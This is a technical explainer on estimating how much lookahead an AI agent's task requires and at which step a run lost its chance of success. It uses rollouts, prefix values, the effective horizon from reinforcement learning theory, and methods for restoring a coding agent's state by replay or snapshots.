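# Estimating effective horizon and pivotal steps in agent trajectories from rollouts

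## What rollouts can measure about an agent's task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes or runs out of steps. A run can last hundreds of steps, but its length doesn't determine how far ahead the agent must look to do the task well. Renaming a function across four hundred files takes a long time, but after each edit the compiler's next error message shows what to fix next. Choosing a database layout may take one command, but a bad choice may do no visible harm until fifty steps later. Researchers can study how much lookahead a task needs, and where a run went wrong, by restarting the agent many times from chosen points and counting how often it succeeds. Each continuation is called a rollout.

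### Task length and lookahead

The familiar measure of length is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating success to human time.

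Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write this out formally. Let $p(t)$ be the agent's probability of success on tasks that take a human time $t$. The horizon at success rate $q$ is then $p^{-1}(q)$, the human time at which the curve passes through $q$. METR's original curve is a logistic one:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

At $p = 1/2$ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

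METR published the latest figures on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update found recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These task lengths are imprecise because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

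All these figures count hours of skilled human work, not machine time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The figures also don't give the nominal horizon, the number of steps a task takes or allows. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) described the measure as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate.

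A long task can be serial in METR's sense without requiring lookahead. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This work clearly requires memory, but an engineer can debug for a whole day by choosing each fix from the error on the screen and the notes so far, without thinking five fixes ahead.

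Task length also leaves much of an agent's success unexplained. METR ran an agent built on GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks from METR's older suite and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Other possible sources of difficulty include lookahead and missing knowledge, but time-horizon data cannot be used to separate their effects.

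The difference matters for improving an agent and for predicting what it will do. If a long task is a chain of locally obvious choices, an agent can complete it by making fewer mistakes per step, but an agent that rarely makes mistakes may still fail a task that requires foresight. Training on tasks that need planning may also favour models that search internally, comparing possible futures before they act, over models that have only learned a good response to each familiar situation. Task length alone is no reason to expect such search, so testing this idea requires a measure of lookahead.

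### The basic terms, in one coding run

Suppose an agent has ten steps to fix a bug in a calendar program that prints some meeting times off by an hour. The fix succeeds if it passes a hidden set of tests. The agent runs the project's own tests and sees one fail (step 1). It opens the file that reads dates (step 2) and edits it (step 3). It runs the failing test again, which now passes (step 4), and submits its work (step 5). The hidden tests fail because the bug was in the file that formats times for display, and the edit only cancelled the error in the one case the visible test covers.

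Each step is one action and the observation that follows it, and the run's trajectory is the full record of its five steps. A prefix is the part of the trajectory up to some point, such as the task and the first two steps. The state is everything that affects what can happen next: the files on disk, the programs running, the number of steps left, and, for a language model, the text it has read so far. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. In this run, the reward is 1 for a submission that passes the hidden tests and 0 for any other action.

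A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The base policy is the fixed agent that finishes runs from a given point. It includes the model, the sampling settings and the scaffold, which is the program that passes text to the model and carries out its commands. A rollout is one run of the base policy from the given point to the end of the task. Because the model samples its actions at random, two rollouts from the same point can end differently.

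Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, supplies three quantities for comparing choices. The action value $Q$ is the total reward to expect from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. In the notation of Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, with $T$ the last step and no discount on later rewards,

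$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T}R(s_{t'},a_{t'})\;\middle|\;s_t,a_t\right]$$

The state value $V$ is the average of these action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, and the advantage $A$ is how much better one action is than that average:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

When the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, $Q$ and $V$ are probabilities of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after step 2 the calendar agent edits the date-reading file with probability 0.25 and opens the formatting file with probability 0.75. It succeeds 20% of the time after the edit and 80% of the time after opening the formatting file. The state value is $0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.65$, so the advantage of the edit is $0.20 - 0.65 = -0.45$ and the advantage of opening the formatting file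 is $0.80 - 0.65 = +0.15$.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, apply the same idea to language-model agents. They write $h_t$ for the history after $t$ steps (the task $x$ with all the actions and observations so far), $B$ for the total number of steps allowed, and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prefix value is

$$V(h_t)=\Pr\left[\,Y=1 \mid h_t,\ \pi,\ \text{budget } B-t\,\right]$$

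The value $V(h_t)$ of a prefix $h_t$ is the probability that the base policy succeeds if it continues from that prefix with the remaining steps. At the start it equals the task's pass rate, $V(h_0)=p(x)$, and at the end it equals the outcome, $V(h_T)=Y$. Rollouts can estimate this probability, which the transcript does not show. For example, if 13 of 20 continuations from the second step succeed, the estimate is 0.65.

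### Two questions for the same tool

Rollouts can estimate how much lookahead an agent needs to choose the right action. A simple method is to try each available action, let the base policy finish the task several times after each one, and keep the action with the best results. Lookahead depth is the number of steps over which all action sequences are tried before the rollouts begin, so this method has a depth of 1.

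Depth 1 is enough after step 2 of the calendar run, where opening the formatting file beats the edit by 0.80 to 0.20, but it can fail elsewhere. For example, running the project's tests first might lead to success 70% of the time, while writing a small script to reproduce the bug leads to success only 55% of the time, because the base policy usually runs the script once and doesn't use it again. But writing the script, printing the intermediate times and then editing the formatting code might succeed 95% of the time, while no three-action sequence beginning with the tests does better than 85%. Depth 1 would then pick the tests, while depth 3 would pick the script. Laidlaw and colleagues formalize this idea as the effective horizon, which combines the depth with the number of rollouts needed to pick optimal actions.

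The other use is to find the step at which a past run gained or lost its chance of success. This requires the prefix values along the path the agent took, and actions it never tried affect those values only through the averages. The step that lowers the chance of success most may not be one that required deep lookahead. The bad edit in the calendar run lowered it a great deal, and a depth-1 comparison would have prevented that edit. The neglected script is the reverse case, since an agent that never writes it will show no drop in value at the step where it missed the chance to do so.

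### Why the drops add up

Shen and colleagues define the value drop at step $t$ as the fall in prefix value across that step, $\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$, so a negative drop is a gain. Here is the calendar run again, with an invented prefix value after each step.

| Step | What the agent did | Prefix value before | Prefix value after | Value drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the project's tests; one failed | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
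| 2 | Opened the date-reading file | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Edited that file | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Ran the failing test again; it passed | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Submitted; the hidden tests failed | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The five drops add up to 0.60, exactly the agent's chance of success before it began. The invented numbers have nothing to do with it. Each intermediate value appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

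$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t=\big[V(h_0)-V(h_1)\big]+\dots+\big[V(h_{T-1})-V(h_T)\big]=p(x)-Y$$

For a failed run, $Y$ is 0 and the drops sum to the initial pass rate, $p(x)$. For a successful run, they sum to $p(x)-1$, a net gain in pass rate.

Dividing each drop by the pass rate gives that step's share of the loss. Step 3 accounts for $0.45/0.60$, or 75%, which makes it the decisive step, meaning the step with the largest drop in a failed run. Step 1 has a share of about −17%, because the test results raised the agent's chance of passing. The shares always sum to one, whether the loss is concentrated in one step or spread over many. The rule cannot locate a loss when the pass rate is close to zero, and if an agent fails every attempt, there is no drop to find. Shen and colleagues, who measured curves of this kind for coding agents on real software bugs, call a task "doomed" if the pass rate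 is at most one in eight.

At step 4, the value halves even though the test passes, because the agent is now more likely to trust its wrong fix and submit it. Someone reading only the transcript could mistake the passing test for progress.

A drop is not always the fault of the action. In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the drop is exactly the negative of the advantage. The edit's advantage was −0.45 and its drop is 0.45. Where results vary, the drop splits into two parts:

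$$\Delta_t=-A^\pi(h_{t-1},a_t)+\big[\,Q^\pi(h_{t-1},a_t)-V(h_t)\,\big]$$

The bracket is luck. If a sensible command happens to hit a network failure, the prefix value may fall although the agent chose well.

### What the numbers depend on

All of these quantities depend on the base policy, the budget and the success test. If the base policy were a stronger agent that detects and reverses its wrong edit, the value after step 3 might be 0.60 instead of 0.20, leaving hardly any drop. If the agent instead made the same bad edit every time it reached that point, the value before the edit would already be 0.20 and the edit would show no drop, because a value drop compares an action with the agent's own average behaviour. Shen and colleagues accept this because they want to know where this particular agent lost the task.

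Each step uses up some of the budget. An agent with seven steps left after a bad edit has time to discover the error, but one with two steps left probably does not. Part of a fall in prefix value may therefore come from having fewer steps left rather than from the step just taken. To separate the two effects, Shen and colleagues run some continuations a second time with the full budget restored.

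If the visible test had determined success, the calendar run would have counted as a success. Its final value would have been 1, its changes in value would have summed to a net gain, and the edit at step 3 might well have counted as the step that made the run succeed.

Required lookahead also depends on the agent that finishes the rollouts, not only on the task. If the calendar agent habitually followed up its scripts properly, writing the script would lead to success 95% of the time instead of 55%. Lookahead of depth 1 would then find the right first action, even though the program and its bug had not changed.

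## The effective horizon in reinforcement learning

The lookahead a task requires depends on the agent that finishes the rollouts, so comparing tasks needs a standard agent. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the random policy, which gives every available action the same probability at every step. This policy has learned nothing, so prior learning cannot make a task look easy.

Researchers introduced the effective horizon to explain why deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose actions, works well in some environments and fails in others. The common algorithms explore largely by acting at random, which in the worst case takes far too long. If an agent has $A$ actions to choose from at each of $T$ steps, and only one of the $A^T$ sequences earns a reward, an algorithm must try about half the sequences for an even chance of finding it. With three actions and 50 steps, that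 takes about $10^{25}$ steps. Yet deep reinforcement learning solves some video games of this size in one or two million steps.

The theory covers deterministic environments with a fixed starting state, where a solution is simply a list of $T$ actions.

### Greedy Over Random Policy

The measure comes from an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which builds this list one action at a time. It has two settings, the lookahead depth $k$ and the number of rollouts $m$. To choose the action for step $i$, GORP does the following:

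1. Start a new episode and replay the actions already chosen for steps 1 to $i-1$.
2. Take $k$ further actions, following one of the $A^k$ possible sequences.
3. Let the random policy finish the episode, and add up the rewards from step $i$ onwards.
4. Repeat this $m$ times for the same sequence and average the totals.
5. Do the same for every other sequence of length $k$.
6. Find the sequence with the highest average, keep its first action, and move on to step $i+1$.

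At depth 1, GORP is the simple method from the calendar run. At depth 2 with three actions, it compares nine pairs of actions but takes only the first action of the best pair, because it will compare nine new pairs at the next step. GORP needs a finite set of actions, so it could not list every possible steering angle, for example.

The cost is easy to count. GORP makes $T$ choices, and for each one it tries $A^k$ sequences with $m$ episodes of $T$ steps:

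$$T \times A^k \times m \times T = T^2A^k m = T^2A^{\,k+\log_A m}$$

The last step only rewrites $m$ as a power of $A$, which puts both settings in the exponent. In the worst case the exponent is the full length $T$, so Laidlaw and colleagues call the new exponent the effective horizon:

$$H_k = k+\log_A m_k, \qquad H=\min_k H_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of rollouts GORP needs at depth $k$ to find an optimal sequence of actions at least half the time. If no number of rollouts is enough, $H_k$ is infinite. With the best settings, GORP therefore needs $T^2A^H$ steps.

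Suppose a task has three actions and 50 steps, and that it needs 243 rollouts per action at depth 1 and 9 rollouts per pair of actions at depth 2. Then $H_1 = 1 + 5 = 6$ and $H_2 = 2 + 2 = 4$. If $H_k$ is larger than 4 at all greater depths, the effective horizon is 4 and GORP needs $50^2 \times 3^4 = 202{,}500$ steps.

A task that needs depth 4 and one rollout per sequence has an effective horizon of 4, and so does a task that needs depth 1 and 27 rollouts per action. An effective horizon of 4 therefore does not mean that an agent must look four steps ahead. Telling these tasks apart requires reporting $k$ separately.

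### When more depth changes the choice

Let $Q^1$ be the action values of the random policy. One round of Q-value iteration replaces the random choice at the next step with the best one:

$$Q^{i+1}_t(s,a)=R(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q^{i}_{t+1}(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. After $k-1$ rounds, $Q^k(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking $a$, then the best possible $k-1$ actions, and then acting at random. GORP at depth $k$ estimates exactly this quantity. An environment is $k$-QVI-solvable if always taking an action with the highest $Q^k$ is optimal.

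A mountain race example from Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, shows how depth 1 can fail. A runner can go over a ridge or through a forest, and each path forks once. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish, worth 1, and the other ends in a chasm, worth 0. Both forest branches reach the finish more slowly, worth 3/4 on average. A runner who picks branches at random averages 1/2 on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest, so $Q^1$ is higher for the forest. But $Q^2$ gives the ridge its full value of 1, because it is computed with the better branch chosen at the fork. The race is therefore 2-QVI-solvable but not 1-QVI-solvable. Extra rollouts at depth 1 would not help, because they would only estimate the same two averages more precisely.

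The depth needed to avoid the same trap can be arbitrarily large. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where one first action gives an immediate reward of 3/4, while a single sequence of $T$ actions, starting with a different action, gives a reward of 1 at the end. At depth $k$, the correct first action has a value of $1/A^{T-k}$, which stays below 3/4 until $k$ reaches $T$.

### The action gap

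Once the depth is sufficient, the number of rollouts depends on how close the best actions are. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best:

$$\Delta^k_t(s)=\max_a Q^k_t(s,a)-\max_{a'\notin \arg\max_a Q^k_t(s,a)}Q^k_t(s,a')$$

For an environment that is $k$-QVI-solvable and has no negative rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$H_k\le k+\max_{t,s,a}\log_A\!\left(\frac{Q^k_t(s,a)\,V^*_t(s)}{\Delta^k_t(s)^2}\right)+\log_A\!\big(6\log(2TA^k)\big)$$

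The maximum covers every state an optimal policy might visit, and $V^*_t(s)$ is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve from state $s$.

The middle term is a sample-size calculation. The total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and $V^*$, so if its average is $Q$, its variance is at most $QV^*$. The number of rollouts needed to tell two averages apart grows with the variance divided by the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the rollouts. The last term is a safety margin that lets GORP get all $T$ choices right in the same run. It grows very slowly and is about 3.2 for three actions, 50 steps and depth 1.

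### Why a late reward need not require deep lookahead

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the bound to four environments, all of which are 1-QVI-solvable.

In one example, a single sequence of $T$ actions earns a reward of 1 and every other sequence earns nothing. After the correct first action, random play finds the rest of the sequence with probability $1/A^{T-1}$. The value $Q$ of that action and the gap both equal this probability, and $V^*$ is 1, so the fraction in the bound is $A^{T-1}$. Ignoring the safety margin, the bound on $H$ is $1+(T-1)=T$, which is no better than trying every sequence. Depth 1 is enough in principle, because a wrong first action never succeeds, but seeing the right one succeed even once takes $A^{T-1}$ rollouts on average.

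In another task, every correct action earns 1 immediately, and the first mistake ends the rewards. The correct first action earns 1, and random play afterwards adds at most 1 on average. This gives $Q\le 2$, a gap of at least 1 and $V^*=T$, so the bound is about $1+\log_A 2T$. With three actions, making the task a hundred times longer adds only about 4.2 to the bound.

Now suppose the environment gives the same rewards as one sum at step $T$, with no reward before then. The effective horizon stays small because GORP compares complete runs, and each run's total is unchanged. On average, a run that starts correctly and continues at random still ends with a larger total than one that starts with a mistake. At later steps, the amount already earned is the same for every option, so it does not affect the gap between them.

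The single rewarded sequence and the delayed payment both give no reward until the end. They differ in whether a good action improves the average result when later actions are poor. If it does, rollouts can detect the benefit however late it arrives. Greater depth is needed when poor later actions make a good action look worse than a bad one, as on the mountain ridge.

The last example is the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The bound is hardest to satisfy at step 10 and gives $H\le 10.2$. This bound corresponds to about 184 million steps, far fewer than the worst case of $10^{25}$. However, two standard deep learning algorithms each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

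Where the game is cut off also matters. With a tighter calculation, Laidlaw and colleagues bound the effective horizon at 7.4 for 20 steps of Freeway, 8.1 for 50 and 9.1 for 70, all at depth 1. At 100 steps the required depth jumps to 39 and the bound to 55.4, but at 200 steps the depth falls to 3 and the bound to 30.3. A longer version of the same game can therefore be easier by this measure.

### Tasks with only success or failure

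Many tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that every such deterministic task is 1-QVI-solvable, provided the policy that finishes the rollouts gives every action a nonzero probability. Any action that leads to the goal in a rollout is optimal, because optimal play after it can also reach the goal. An action that rules out success never leads to the goal in a rollout.

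This is consistent with the calendar example, where the choice was the tests at depth 1 and the script at depth 3. Under the theorem, an action is optimal if perfect play could still succeed afterwards, so the tests and the script tie if both leave the bug fixable. The calendar example compared an imperfect agent's chances of success after each action, and greater depth can change which action is chosen on that basis.

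The cost in rollouts can still be high. Let $p$ be the lowest probability that the policy reaches the goal after any action from which the goal is still reachable. Then

$$H\le 1+\log_A\frac{\log(2T)}{p}$$

In a small gridworld where an agent has 100 steps to reach a green square, $p$ is about 0.00137 and the bound is 8.52. The tighter calculation gives less than 1.64, so the bound can greatly overstate the difficulty.

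*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the same principle to language models solving mathematics problems. Each token extends the text deterministically, and the answer is either right or wrong, so always choosing the token with the highest value under the random policy is optimal. But this requires knowing the values, and estimating them by brute force would be hopeless because random tokens almost never form a correct solution.

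The bound can also change if the agent can think before it acts. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study "thought actions", which change an agent's internal state but not its environment, like the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Suppose an agent reaches the goal with probability at least $p_0$ in its usual state and at least $p_1$ after a certain thought, which it has with probability at least $p_c$. Hanna and Corrado prove that if $p_c p_1>p_0$, thought actions lower the upper bound on the effective horizon, though not necessarily the effective horizon itself. With invented values of $p_0=0.01$, $p_1=0.20$ and $p_c=0.25$, the agent's guaranteed chance of success rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The environment is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the agent's initial policy.

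### Two other horizons

"Effective horizon" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives $n$ steps later by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. For tasks that continue indefinitely, *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the effective horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps when $\gamma=0.99$. This measures how quickly rewards lose weight with delay, so it is the same for an easy task and a hard one with the same discount. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly set $\gamma=1$, which makes the older quantity infinite, but theirs stays finite.

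A more closely related measure is the effective planning window, $W$, the smallest number of steps an agent must plan over to act optimally if it ignores every reward after the window. It starts from the immediate reward $R(s,a)$, whereas the effective horizon, $H$, starts from the random policy's value. When every correct action is rewarded immediately, $W$ is 1. Moving all those rewards to the end raises $W$ to $T$ but barely changes $H$.

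### Testing the measure on 155 environments

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues needed exact action values, which required a table of every state and what each action does there. They built such tables for 155 deterministic environments and named the collection BRIDGE. It contains 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen game collection and 33 gridworlds. The environments have 3 to 18 actions and run for 10 to 200 steps.

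They then trained two deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each environment for up to five million steps. PPO directly adjusts the probabilities of a policy's actions, while DQN learns action values and usually takes the action with the highest value.

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on the random policy's values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy on the random policy's values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

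Depth 1 was therefore enough in 104 of the 155 environments, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved. PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where depth 1 was enough and 29% of the others. The 24 failures in the top row show that a task can need little depth and still take too many samples.

The full measure also accounts for the number of rollouts. The next table compares its predictions of training time with those of four other formulas. Rank correlation measures how well a formula orders the environments by difficulty, and the error factor is the typical ratio between the predicted and actual number of steps. Both metrics include only the environments that the algorithm solved.

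| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Error factor, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Error factor, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 | 80,000 |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.27 | 3.9 million |
| Number of states, actions and steps | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
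| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 0.15 | 55 billion |

The effective horizon ranks the environments best, and about as well as one algorithm's training time predicts the other's (0.77). It also predicts with 86% accuracy whether PPO will succeed at all, compared with 75% for the planning window. The formula based on the number of states gives estimates closer to the actual training times but ranks the environments poorly.

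The sample is less varied than one might expect from 155 environments, partly because Breakout appears eight times, cut off at different lengths. The games are also short because the analysis needs complete tables. In most of the Atari versions, an agent acts twice per second, so ten steps cover five seconds of play. Some tables still took about five days to build and analyse, and Laidlaw and colleagues left out any version with more than 100 million states.

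They could not calculate the effective horizon for full-length games, so they ran GORP on seven Atari games of up to 27,000 steps. With a depth of 1 and the number of rollouts tuned for each game, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and only one of the two in three others. This suggests that shallow lookahead is often enough in longer games too, but it does not test the formula.

The effective horizon does not account for learning that transfers between steps, which seems to matter in Pong. On a 30-step version, GORP needed over 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks in PPO and DQN learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in later rounds. GORP works out each step separately, so it cannot transfer anything between them.

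Theoretical results suggest a link between GORP and deep learning algorithms. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two variants of GORP that more closely resemble PPO and DQN, and proved similar bounds for them. Karwowski and Douglas offer another explanation. They call a policy incoherent when it chooses actions as if an earlier, untrained policy would make the later choices, like the runner who avoids the ridge. In 140 small random environments, they found a correlation of 0.244 between this incoherence and an estimate of the effective horizon, with a 95% interval from 0.082 to 0.394. This weak correlation leaves most of the variation in the effective horizon unexplained.

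### Changing the rewards or the policy

A useful measure of difficulty should also predict what makes a task easier. One common technique is reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress without changing the optimal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the gridworlds, with rewards for moving closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They compared the predicted and actual changes in training time.

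For PPO, the correlation was 0.48 for the effective horizon and 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, it was 0.35 for the effective horizon and 0.70 for the planning window. The effective horizon also predicted the size of the change poorly, and was typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change would have been off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, but these results support a much weaker claim.

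Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO from policies that already had some skill, in 82 environments. They trained the Atari policies to imitate recorded human play and the Procgen policies on other levels of the same games. They also trained the policies to avoid giving any action a very low probability, because their theory predicts that this helps. They then recalculated the effective horizon, using the pre-trained policy to finish the rollouts, and report that the new values accurately predicted the change in training time. Three of the four other formulas in the comparison don't account for the starting policy, so they were not serious competitors.

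As in the calendar run, the recalculated value describes the policy that finishes the rollouts as well as the game.

### Environments with chance

GORP relies on replaying a list of actions to return to the same state. If chance affects what happens, the same list can lead somewhere different each time, and the best next action depends on where the agent ends up. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined a version that does not refer to GORP. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

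$$\bar H_k=k+\log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}, \qquad \bar H=\min_k \bar H_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the smallest action gap at any step and in any state. If the environment is not $k$-QVI-solvable, $\bar H_k$ is infinite. With ten actions and a smallest gap of 0.1, $\bar H_k$ is $k+2$, and with a gap of 0.01 it is $k+4$. In deterministic environments, $\bar H$ is an upper bound on the original measure, apart from a small logarithmic term. It can be much too high, because a single state with a tiny gap determines the result even if an agent almost never goes there.

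Their new algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), replaces GORP's averages with predictions. For each step $i$, it collects $m$ episodes that follow the policy learned so far up to that step and act at random afterwards. It trains a neural network on these episodes to predict the random policy's values $k-1$ steps later. It then works backwards to step $i$, each time training the network to predict the immediate reward plus the best value at the next step. The learned policy for step $i$ takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the network can estimate values for states it has never seen, SQIRL need not visit the same state twice. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the amount of data it needs is exponential only in $\bar H_k$, if the network's predictions are accurate enough on the kind of data it was trained on.

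SQIRL was tested on 155 BRIDGE environments with "sticky actions", a 25% chance at each step that the environment repeats the previous action. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none where both failed. Its training times had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's.

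Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, trying depths from 1 to 5 and searching for the smallest $m$ that worked. SQIRL's success shows that shallow lookahead from random play is often enough even when outcomes vary. It is weaker evidence for the formula for $\bar H$, because they compared the algorithms' training times with each other, not with the formula's predictions.

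## Restarting an agent from the middle of a run

GORP can return to an earlier state by replaying its actions, but a coding agent works on a real computer, where a repeated command may print a different time, process number or test order. To estimate the value of a prefix, researchers must restore both the computer and the agent's message history to their state at the end of that prefix.

Suppose a researcher wants the prefix value after step 2 of the calendar run, which had a budget of ten steps. Each continuation takes six operations:

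1. Rebuild the environment as it was after step 2.
2. Compare it with the record of the original run.
3. Give the agent its own messages and observations up to that point, with nothing added.
4. Set the budget to the eight steps that remain.
5. Draw a new random seed and let the agent run to the end.
6. Score the result with the same hidden tests.

If one of the first four operations goes wrong, extra continuations only give a more precise value for the wrong prefix.

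### Replaying the recorded commands

Shen and colleagues rebuilt their states by replaying recorded commands. Their agent fixed bugs inside a container, an isolated copy of the files and programs a task needs. For each selected run, they started a fresh container and re-executed the commands in order, with the recorded time limits. After every step, they compared the output, return code and set of changed files with the record. At the first mismatch, they dropped the whole run and drew a replacement of the same type.

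An exact comparison would reject runs over trivial differences, so 26 rules, fixed before the first agent run, masked values such as timestamps, temporary paths and memory addresses. Output with the same lines, or even the same characters, in a different order also counted as a match. Matching on characters alone can miss real differences, such as "12 failed" versus "21 failed", though the check on changed files gives some protection.

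Replaying from the start for every continuation would be slow, so they saved the container as an image at step 0, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the last step. To restart from step 23, they could load the image from step 20 and replay three commands under the same checks.

### Which runs replay loses

Only 70 of 94 trajectories replayed successfully. In 22 of the 24 failures, the first mismatch was in a command's output, typically a random token, the name of a database savepoint or the order of items in a hash-based structure. Test runs and Python scripts accounted for 14 of the failures.

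A small error rate per step is enough to cause such a loss. If each step of a 60-step run had an independent 99.5% chance of matching the original, only 74% of runs would replay to the end. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) re-executed 100 actions three times each and reproduced every result, but the agents' task was only to find the relevant files. A test of 100 actions can also easily miss a problem of this size, since an environment with 99.5% reliable actions would pass it about 61% of the time.

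The share of runs lost to failed replay varied with how the run ended and how long it was. Among the failed runs that Shen and colleagues selected for measurement, 90% of those that hit the step limit replayed successfully, compared with 71% of the shorter runs that submitted a fix and 60% of the longer ones. Runs that hit the limit therefore made up 31% of the selected failures but 38% of those measured, and these are the runs where the budget matters most. Shen and colleagues repeated their main analyses without the runs that hit the limit, which deals with this imbalance.

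Replacing a run that fails the replay check with one of the same length and ending does not correct for bias within that group, because the replacement must pass the same check. An agent that runs many tests and scripts has more chances to print something random, which can make replay fail, but it also has more chances to notice a mistake and recover. If replay removes such runs more often, the remaining sample could understate how often agents recover.

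A more lenient check would keep more runs but admit wrong states. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) rebuild lost starting environments from records of real users' sessions. They replay the recorded tool calls, use a language model to score from 0 to 1 how well each result matches the record, and repair the environment where scores are low. The mean score was 0.9175, but a mean can hide a serious error, since a run with 49 perfect calls and one complete mismatch scores 0.98. Such an error may be acceptable in a new benchmark task, which every agent starts from the beginning, but one wrong file can change the value of a particular prefix.

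### Saving snapshots instead

Restoring a snapshot saved during the original run doesn't require re-executing earlier steps, so random output can't alter the restored state. A snapshot restores only what it contains. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for agents that search for bug fixes and often return to earlier states. In the table, the container-image row gives the paper's general range, and the other rows give measured averages.

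| Method | What it restores | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and replay the commands | Files, and processes if the commands reproduce them | 0.3 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
| Container image | Files only | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Virtual-machine snapshot, three systems | Files, processes and memory | 0.6–1.1 s | 0.4–2.6 s |
| DeltaBox | Files, processes and memory | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

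At this speed, replay would take about 71 minutes for 300 continuations, while the fastest of the three virtual-machine systems would take about two minutes. Replay also takes longer when the restart point is later in the run. DeltaBox's further speedup matters for a search that backtracks constantly, but it makes little difference when each continuation involves dozens of language model calls.

Replay needs almost no storage beyond the record. Full snapshots need much more, even though little changes from one step to the next. Dong and colleagues found that an average step changed about 0.005% of the file system and 12.2% of process memory. Saving only the changes makes it practical to keep snapshots of every step, especially if they can leave out memory.

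*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the agent so that a disk snapshot is enough to restart it. Every command must finish before the next begins, and background processes are forbidden, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. *SPROUT* saves a snapshot after each turn and never in the middle of one, because when an agent issues three commands at once, no message history corresponds to the moment after the second.

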